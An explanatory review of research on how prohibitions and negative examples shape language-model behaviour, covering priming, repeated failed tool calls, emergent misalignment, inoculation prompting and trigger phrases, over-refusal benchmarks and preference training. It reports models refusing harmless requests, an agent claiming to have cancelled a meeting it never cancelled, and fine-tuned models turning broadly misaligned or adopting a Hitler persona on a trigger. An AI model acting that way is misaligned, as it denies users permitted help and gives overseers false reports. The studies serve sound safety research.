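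Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The model gave one-word answers to 2,500 questions, such as what the capital of France is. Rana measured how likely the model was to give the expected answer, then told it not to use that word and counted how often it used the word anyway in 16 attempts per question.

| Chance of the word without the instruction | Questions | Attempts that used the forbidden word |
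|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

The instruction failed most often where the forbidden word was the natural answer, but it also helped most there. Rana's figures imply that, averaged over successes and failures, it cut the word's probability by about 56 percentage points in the last row. In the first row it made almost no difference on average and may have raised the probability slightly.

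Rana then looked at the 624 questions on which the model, always choosing the most likely continuation, used the forbidden word. In 27% of these failures, the instruction had raised the word's probability, as priming would. In 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 10 points, but not enough to prevent the word, and in the rest it had little effect. It had also raised the probability in 13% of the successes. Priming therefore does happen, but most failures were cases of weak suppression.

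Failures on questions from the first row are weaker evidence of priming than they seem. The instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points in these cases, but there were only 62 of them, and a word that starts out unlikely can hardly become the model's top answer unless its probability rises. The model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the prompt, is also misleading, because it was higher for the forbidden word than for "Do not" in 93% of successes as well as 90% of failures.

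Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the paper's first version. The results still come from one model, and the task is awkward because many of the questions have only one good answer, which the model isn't allowed to give.

The game of Taboo allows more alternatives. A player must describe a word without using five related words printed on a card, and can usually find other wording. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian cards to two open models. When Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) saw only the word to describe, 34.0% of its descriptions happened to follow the rules. When the prompt also listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them, 91.2% did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the same addition raised the figure from 24.7% to 72.2%, and to 97.4% when the model reasoned before answering.

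Overall, the lists made the models use the forbidden words much less, though they may have had the opposite effect on a few cards. This suggests that priming is not the main effect of naming a word.

Some researchers compare priming in language models to the white bear effect, in which people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of it more. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) reports that a forbidden concept rebounds immediately after an instruction not to mention it. The rebound was stronger when a longer or related passage came between the instruction and the answer. Repetition helped the models suppress the concept. This could matter for agents, which may read a lot of related text between receiving a prohibition and acting.

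However, the size of any rebound depends on the comparison. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activity. A forbidden concept was much easier to recover than one the prompt never mentioned, but generally harder to recover than one it mentioned without forbidding. So a prohibition can make an agent consider an action it otherwise wouldn't have, and still make it less likely to take that action than a neutral mention would.

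### Why agents repeat a failed call

A software agent acts by writing calls, which are short commands that another program carries out. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and its error message to a transcript. The model reads both before it tries again, and the error message is supposed to keep it from repeating the mistake.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this with six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, the models could call twelve tools for handling things such as files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan compared the probabilities of four possible calls, one correct and three wrong, before and after one of the wrong calls failed. On average, the probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

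The models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might have copied the call because it was in the transcript. To separate the two, Gumaan also recorded the same call followed by a neutral reply, "Call recorded." Let p₀ be the probability of writing the call before the attempt, p₁ its probability after the neutral reply, and p₂ its probability after the error message. Then

log(p₂/p₀) = log(p₁/p₀) + log(p₂/p₁)

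The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. In natural logarithms, the total was about 17.4, of which the copied text accounted for 14.5, or 83%. (The numbers are large because they add up over every part of the call.)

The second term was slightly positive, perhaps because the error message mentioned the tool and the faulty argument again. It would have been clearly negative if the models had learned from the message. In a second test, where the models repaired short Python programs, the error message pushed them slightly away from the faulty program, but the copied text had an opposite effect about 61 times as strong. These models can apparently make some use of an error message, but not enough to outweigh the effect of the text next to it.

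The failed calls were often near misses, with one wrong argument or value. Having one in the transcript made the correct call more likely too, because the two shared most of their text, but it increased the likelihood of the failed call much more. The similarity helps a learner that eliminates rules, since only one difference can explain the failure. A learner that copies is more likely to produce the wrong version than the correct one, because the wrong version is already in the transcript.

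Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the explanation. An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability, and quoting the call again inside the error message raised it further.

Gumaan then let one of the models, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks by itself.

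| What the model saw after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Nothing, because the software deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
| The call and the error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |
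| A description of the failure, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition much worse. The model always produced the most likely continuation, so when the software put it back in the same situation, it wrote the same call. More random sampling would make this repetition less likely. The transcript therefore needs to show that an attempt failed, preferably without the exact text of the call.

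Less repetition didn't lead to more success, however. The model solved two fewer tasks with the description than with the ordinary transcript, which could easily be chance, and many failures had nothing to do with repetition. For example, the model sometimes wrote that it had cancelled a meeting when it hadn't called the cancellation tool. With the instruction not to repeat failed calls, it solved four more tasks, although the instruction's effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

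All six models are tiny by current standards, and the effect was weaker in the larger models within a family. If the trend continued, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. But that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

### Training on code marked "do not use"

A developer who wants a model to avoid insecure code might include examples of it in the training data, each with a clear warning. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Some versions trained on insecure code presented as correct, and others on insecure code with labels such as "DO NOT USE". All the training sets also contained ordinary secure code. Enkhbayar then asked the models for new code, such as a database query, and checked whether that code had the same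 weaknesses.

| Training data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the weaknesses, without code | 33.3% |
| Stories and news that mention such weaknesses | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Every output from the model trained on warnings included a warning label, even though about a quarter of its outputs contained no insecure code. The model seems to have learned the label as part of what it should write. This makes sense because this kind of training rewards a model for predicting all the text in its examples, including the warnings, and doesn't train it to do the opposite of what follows a warning.

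The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that warnings have no effect. Enkhbayar's table of results gives no sample sizes. All six percentages are consistent with 30 outputs per condition, which would make the difference two outputs. With samples that small, a 95% confidence interval would run from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. It is clearer that training on code with warnings left the model far more likely to write insecure code than before.

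The study has a single author and tests one small model on one kind of task. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that a model will treat a bad example as something to avoid just because it comes with a warning.

### When the framing does matter

In other experiments, the words around a bad example changed what models learned from it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

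As a control, Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. These models did not develop the broader misbehaviour. The researchers suggested that the new requests provided an innocent explanation for the code, so training did not teach the models malicious intentions.

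The control changed how far the behaviour spread, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained this way still wrote insecure code.

Some of the broader misbehaviour can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the average rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers added that they were preparing materials for a class. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

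Tan and colleagues' method, inoculation prompting, deliberately uses priming. In the training prompts, the developer tells the model to show the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction after training. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in each prompt. Without that instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

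Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general habits. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so the model learns to use them. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data similarly greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A similar-looking prompt that described a coding assistant but didn't mention errors did not have this effect.

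A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that a prompt protects better the more strongly it elicits the bad behaviour before training. This limits the method when prompts can't elicit the behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to elicit it at all, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

The words of the training prompt can also become a trigger for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the trained models their names, using the same answer format as in training. Without a special prompt, most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without the inoculation prompt did so 31% of the time.

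With the original prompt, the inoculated models gave that answer nearly every time. They also gave it at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The prohibition triggered the behaviour it was supposed to prevent, presumably because it shared words with the training prompt. Rates varied widely between trained models, and a differently worded inoculation prompt caused much less of this problem.

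The position of the framing may explain why it mattered here and not in Enkhbayar's experiment. In the educational data and in inoculation prompting, the framing is part of the prompt, so the model can learn to behave one way with it and another way without it. Wang and colleagues' notes on failed runs, which helped agents, were also in the prompt. Enkhbayar's model instead learned to write the warnings itself. None of these studies compared the two positions using the same examples, so this remains a guess.

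### Do frontier models do the same?

There are no known tests of priming, failed calls or warning labels on the frontier models of 2026, though some recent experiments study related behaviour.

The closest study, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026), compared direct and prohibitive instructions by adding one rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The direct version told the agent to add a certain comment to every Python function it wrote or changed. The prohibitive version told it never to write or change a function without that comment.

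| Model | Followed the direct rule | Followed the prohibitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 17.3% |

The difference was very large for Sonnet 5 but not statistically significant for Opus 5. Both versions name the comment that the agent should write, so this isn't evidence of priming. "Never … without" is also an awkward way to ask for something, and the researchers tested only one sentence of each type. Still, the result suggests that rewording a prohibition as a direct instruction can matter a great deal for some current models.

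A model can also violate a prohibition simply by restating it. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), models had to write without using a particular letter. Of Claude Opus 4.7's 146 failures, 46 occurred because it restated the rule in words that contained the letter. The experiment doesn't show whether models used the letter more often than they would have without the rule.

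Copying from context persists in larger models. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents running recent Claude and GPT models a project whose code was in a different style from the one the agents normally preferred. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials, but the researchers had asked them to follow the project's conventions.

The agents could also stop copying when given a written rule that took priority over the existing code. In 60 trials with two of the agents, the rule produced working code in the new style 59 times, compared with 38 times for a code example alone and never without guidance. By contrast, an instruction barely changed how likely Gumaan's small models were to copy a failed call. But the existing code in this experiment was a precedent, not a mistake, so we can't tell whether a frontier model would treat a failed call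 the same way.

### How to present a forbidden example

A user deciding whether to name a forbidden action should consider how likely the agent is to take it. An agent clearing a full disk may well delete large backups, so a ban on deleting them could prevent a lot of harm. It is much less likely to post the user's files on a public website, and naming it may only introduce the idea. A general rule, such as "Ask me before you share anything", covers the second case without describing it. For the same reason, Rana suggests naming a category instead of a single word, but hasn't tested this. A broad category could also make the agent avoid things the user would allow.

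Near misses are especially difficult because the details that make them informative are also text that an agent can copy. Suppose the user stops an agent from deleting an old report that has no backup. The transcript could leave out the command and record, "The user refused the deletion of an old file that had no backup." This keeps the attributes the agent needs to work out the rule. Recording only "The last deletion failed" would be even less likely to encourage copying, but it would give the agent nothing to learn from. Gumaan expects descriptions to work worst when the mistake is in one specific value, since the agent may need to see what it wrote.

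It may also help to end with what the agent should do instead, such as "Make a backup first, then ask again," so that if the agent copies the most recent text, it copies something useful. None of the experiments on failed calls tested this, though earlier experiments found that models could benefit from seeing a wrong answer when the correct one was beside it.

Developers who train on forbidden examples should say in the prompt that the example is forbidden, or train the model to prefer an acceptable response over the forbidden one. A warning comment inside the code is not enough. They should also test the trained model with prompts that resemble the training data, including prompts that prohibit the behaviour, because ordinary questions may not reveal what it has learned.

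If an action must never happen, the software around the agent should block it. In the Taboo experiment, preventing Gemma from writing any form of the forbidden words raised its success rate to 98.5%. But the block has to cover more than the exact text. In one of Gumaan's tasks, the model wrote the same failing call five times in a row. When exact repeats were blocked, it wrote the same call with pieces of the error message added to the end, and every attempt still failed.

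## When avoidance spreads to permitted behaviour

Priming makes forbidden behaviour more likely. A negative example can also cause the opposite mistake, overextended avoidance, in which a learner avoids permitted cases because they resemble forbidden ones.

### Pigeons and shades of green

In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson reported an experiment in which pigeons earned food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green, but not at one of 560 nm, which is slightly yellower. When Hanson tested them with other colours, they strongly preferred 540 nm to the 550 nm that had earned them food, an effect called peak shift. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) points out that the pigeons pecked far less at 530 nm and below, so they hadn't learned a rule like "the greener the better".

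Hanson trained other pigeons with the unrewarded light at 555, 570 or 590 nm. The closer this light was to the rewarded light at 550 nm, the further the pigeons' preference shifted away from the unrewarded light.

*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes the usual explanation, that learning about one colour spreads to similar colours. Suppose getting food at 550 nm raises the tendency to peck at that colour by 1 unit, and getting none at 560 nm lowers the tendency there by 0.8 units. Both effects spread to other colours in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm.

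| Test colour | Added by food at 550 nm | Subtracted by no food at 560 nm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 540 nm | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 550 nm | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 560 nm | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The rewarded colour gains the most but also loses a lot, because it is close to the unrewarded one. The total is highest at about 542 nm. Moving the unrewarded light to 570 nm shifts this peak to 545 nm, and moving it to 590 nm shifts the peak to 549 nm. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Hanson's pattern.

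A near miss can therefore sharpen a boundary but also move the learner away from good cases near it. Suppose the user lets an agent delete a 31-day-old file but forbids it to delete a 29-day-old one. Candidate elimination would place the limit between 29 and 31 days and allow the agent to delete any older file. An agent that learned like the pigeons might be most confident about deleting 40-day-old files, hesitate over the 31-day-old file it had permission to delete, and be unsure about files from last year.

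People sometimes show peak shift too. Livesey and McLaren taught people to tell apart two very similar greens, then tested them on 15 colours from greenish yellow to greenish blue. At first, people were most accurate on colours slightly outside the training pair. Later in the test, they were most accurate at the extremes, as they would be if they had worked out a rule such as "the bluer ones go on the right". In a second experiment, the early peak was linked to being unable to say how the two greens differed.

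Lee and Livesey encouraged people to use a rule, then made it hard for one group to apply on half of the test items. That group showed peak shift, while a group that could use its rule throughout did not. So putting the difference into words may both show people which feature matters and keep them from retreating too far from the boundary.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers call it over-refusal when a language model declines harmless requests. The best-known test for it is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. With both sets, a model can't do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. In the original tests, Llama 2 with its default instructions fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

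Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. They made some of the unsafe prompts by changing safe ones as little as possible, so "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights" became "strangle a person". DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, a model that also handles images, refused 27.4% according to the results table, although the text gives 57.2%. It also refused the largest share of unsafe prompts, about 91%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1.

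Yuan and colleagues also tested longer conversations, each based on a scenario that made the later requests acceptable, such as a debate for an ethics course. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of these requests on average. But after the first turn, the models received only the latest request and up to four of their own previous answers. Some refusals may have been reasonable, because the model no longer had the description of the scenario that made the request safe.

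### Models that refuse more of everything

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested newer models on freshly written prompts that they were unlikely to have seen in training. The harmful prompts came from documented incidents involving AI, and the harmless ones used similar-sounding language about safe topics. The table shows nine of the 14 models in the main results. A harmful request counted as handled safely if the model refused or gave a safe answer.

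| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-120B | 99.4% | 12.7% | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 83.0 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% | 89.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 90.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 0.0% | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 51.7% | 1.3% | 50.4 |

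Models that handled more harmful requests safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the two rates is about 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Deniz and colleagues conclude that models have something close to a single scale from compliance to refusal, because current training can't fully separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

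The single scale doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 4.5 refused a tenth as many harmless requests as Claude 3.5 and scored only six points lower on the harmful ones, and GPT-5 also did well on both. Gemma-3-1B has the largest difference in the table, possibly because such a small model's attempts at harmful tasks often look safe. The rates don't measure how often people encounter over-refusal in everyday use, because Deniz and colleagues favoured difficult prompts on which models disagreed.

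Experiments on models' internal activity suggest why refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found 11 patterns of internal activity linked to different kinds of refusal, and strengthening any one of them made models refuse more requests of both kinds. But recognising a harmful request does not always lead to refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in less common languages even when their internal activity still distinguished those requests from harmless ones.

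A model can therefore improve by getting better at telling the two kinds of request apart, or by changing how suspicious a request must seem before the model refuses it. Changing only that threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model is consistent. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for cases in which a model refuses a harmless request but answers a paraphrase of it. They started with 2,000 prompts and generated five paraphrases of each. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, then scored how differently the model had processed the refused and answered prompts.

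Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but Anonto and colleagues classified 40.9% of Mistral's refusals as severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

That contrast exaggerates how different the two models are. A refusal counted as severe if it scored at least 0.75, and the average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. Most of each model's scores were within about 0.04 of its average, so a fairly small difference in averages put many of Mistral's refusals above the cut-off and almost none of Qwen's. The score also depends on each model's own word representations and isn't a count of reversed decisions. The study provides stronger evidence that wording can change a model's answer than it does that Mistral is a hundred times less consistent than Qwen.

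If refusals depend on wording, a near miss may teach a model to avoid the example's wording as well as the harmful request. A user who rephrases a refused question and gets an answer can't tell where the model's boundary is.

### When training lowers both responses

Some ways of training on negative examples can make avoidance spread. In preference training, a developer gives the model a prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, tries to minimise

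−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the model's current probability of giving a response, and π₀ is its probability before training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that scales the difference.

The loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.40, and training lowers the preferred response to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.02. If β is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But it is also half as likely as before, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 0.20 to 0.78.

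Training a model to prefer one response over another can make the preferred response less likely. In 2024 Noam Razin and colleagues called this effect "likelihood displacement" and showed that it can make a model less safe. To make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, they trained it on pairs of responses to such requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the pairs both responses were refusals, so making one refusal less likely also made similar refusals less likely, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. In a simpler case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely.

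This is the opposite of over-refusal, but the same process could in principle cause over-refusal too. Suppose a developer prefers "I'll delete the report, since it has a backup" to "I'll delete the report". Training on that preference could make both responses less likely, and the agent might then refuse to delete the report at all. Razin and colleagues didn't test that case.

Displacement was worst when the model's internal representations of the two responses were similar. Minimal pairs of responses may therefore be especially risky, even though their similarity is what makes them informative to a learner that eliminates rules. Razin and colleagues found that a score based on these representations predicted displacement well, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted it poorly, so similar wording isn't a reliable warning sign.

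Removing the pairs with the highest scores reduced the problem and worked better than adding a second objective that directly rewards the preferred response. But this filtering could also remove the near misses that best show where the boundary is.

Other researchers have changed the training instead. Earlier in 2024, Arka Pal and colleagues had proposed a penalty that applies whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was before training. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland later explained how making an unlikely response even less likely can concentrate probability on whatever was already most likely. They suggested first training the model to produce both the preferred and the rejected response, so that the rejected one is no longer so unlikely when preference training begins.

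In 2025 Wenlong Deng and colleagues found a related problem in reinforcement learning on maths questions, where penalising wrong solutions could hinder the learning of correct ones that shared some of their steps. Their method reduces the penalty on the parts of a wrong solution that interfere most with this learning.

Training on negative examples doesn't have to cause likelihood displacement. Developers can detect it by tracking the probability of the preferred response during training, as well as the gap between that probability and the rejected response's.

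### Teaching both sides of the boundary

Another approach is to pair requests instead of responses, and teach the model to refuse one and answer the other. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested this on political persuasion. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same political topics.

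The model was first trained only on examples of refusals. In one version, its refusal rate on manipulative political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. The refusals also spread well beyond politics. The model refused 2% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts before training and 74% (185) afterwards. The same training reduced unsafe answers on three general tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, so a developer who checked only harmful requests would have considered the training a great success.

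The researchers then generated harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. One harmless request in the test set is a question about the role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy. Its harmful counterpart is an instruction to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. During training, the model learned to reproduce refusals to the harmful requests. For the harmless ones, the method penalised it for moving away from the answers it would have given before training. Unlike preference training, the method never makes a response less likely just to widen the gap between it and a preferred response.

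The table shows how often models refused each half of 1,539 pairs not used in training. The first comparison comes from an earlier training stage than the other two. R1-Distill is a second model of similar size.

| Model and training data | Harmful half refused | Harmless half refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, refusals only | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| With harmless counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals and general harmless requests | 90.6% | 53.0% |
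| With harmless counterparts | 87.8% | 4.6% |
| R1-Distill, refusals and general harmless requests | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| With harmless counterparts | 81.0% | 28.7% |

In the first comparison, adding the counterparts made the model answer 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. Some of the drop in wrong refusals therefore came at the expense of answering more harmful requests, but that trade can't account for most of the improvement. Suppose the model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. If training had only raised the threshold enough to cut refusals of harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, refusals of harmful ones would have fallen to about 54%. They fell only to 87.7%, so the model must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

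Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake is and how common each kind of request is. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the new model is better unless answering a harmful request is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If harmless requests are much more common, as they are for most assistants, the new model is better even when that ratio is considerably higher.

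The improvement also did not extend to XSTest in the two comparisons that started with general harmless requests. Adding the counterparts left refusals there at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and changed them from 18.0% to 19.2% for R1-Distill. Other harmless examples did reduce XSTest refusals, which fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from another source with the model's own checked answers to general requests. A developer may therefore need permitted examples near each boundary as well as a broad range of ordinary ones.

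The experiment doesn't show how much the pairing itself contributed, because it didn't include a comparison with the same number of unpaired harmless political questions, which might have helped nearly as much. The small rise in harmful answers is also less certain than the large fall in refusals of harmless questions, because repeating some of the training runs with a different random seed changed the refusal rate for the harmful halves of the pairs by up to 3.1 points.

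The model may also have learned a simpler rule than the researchers intended. In both published example pairs, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for something. A model that answered questions and refused instructions to argue would get both pairs right without recognising manipulation. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so they might not reveal this. A better test would include harmless instructions, such as "Write a neutral summary of the refugee policy", and harmful questions, such as "Which false claims would turn voters against refugees?"
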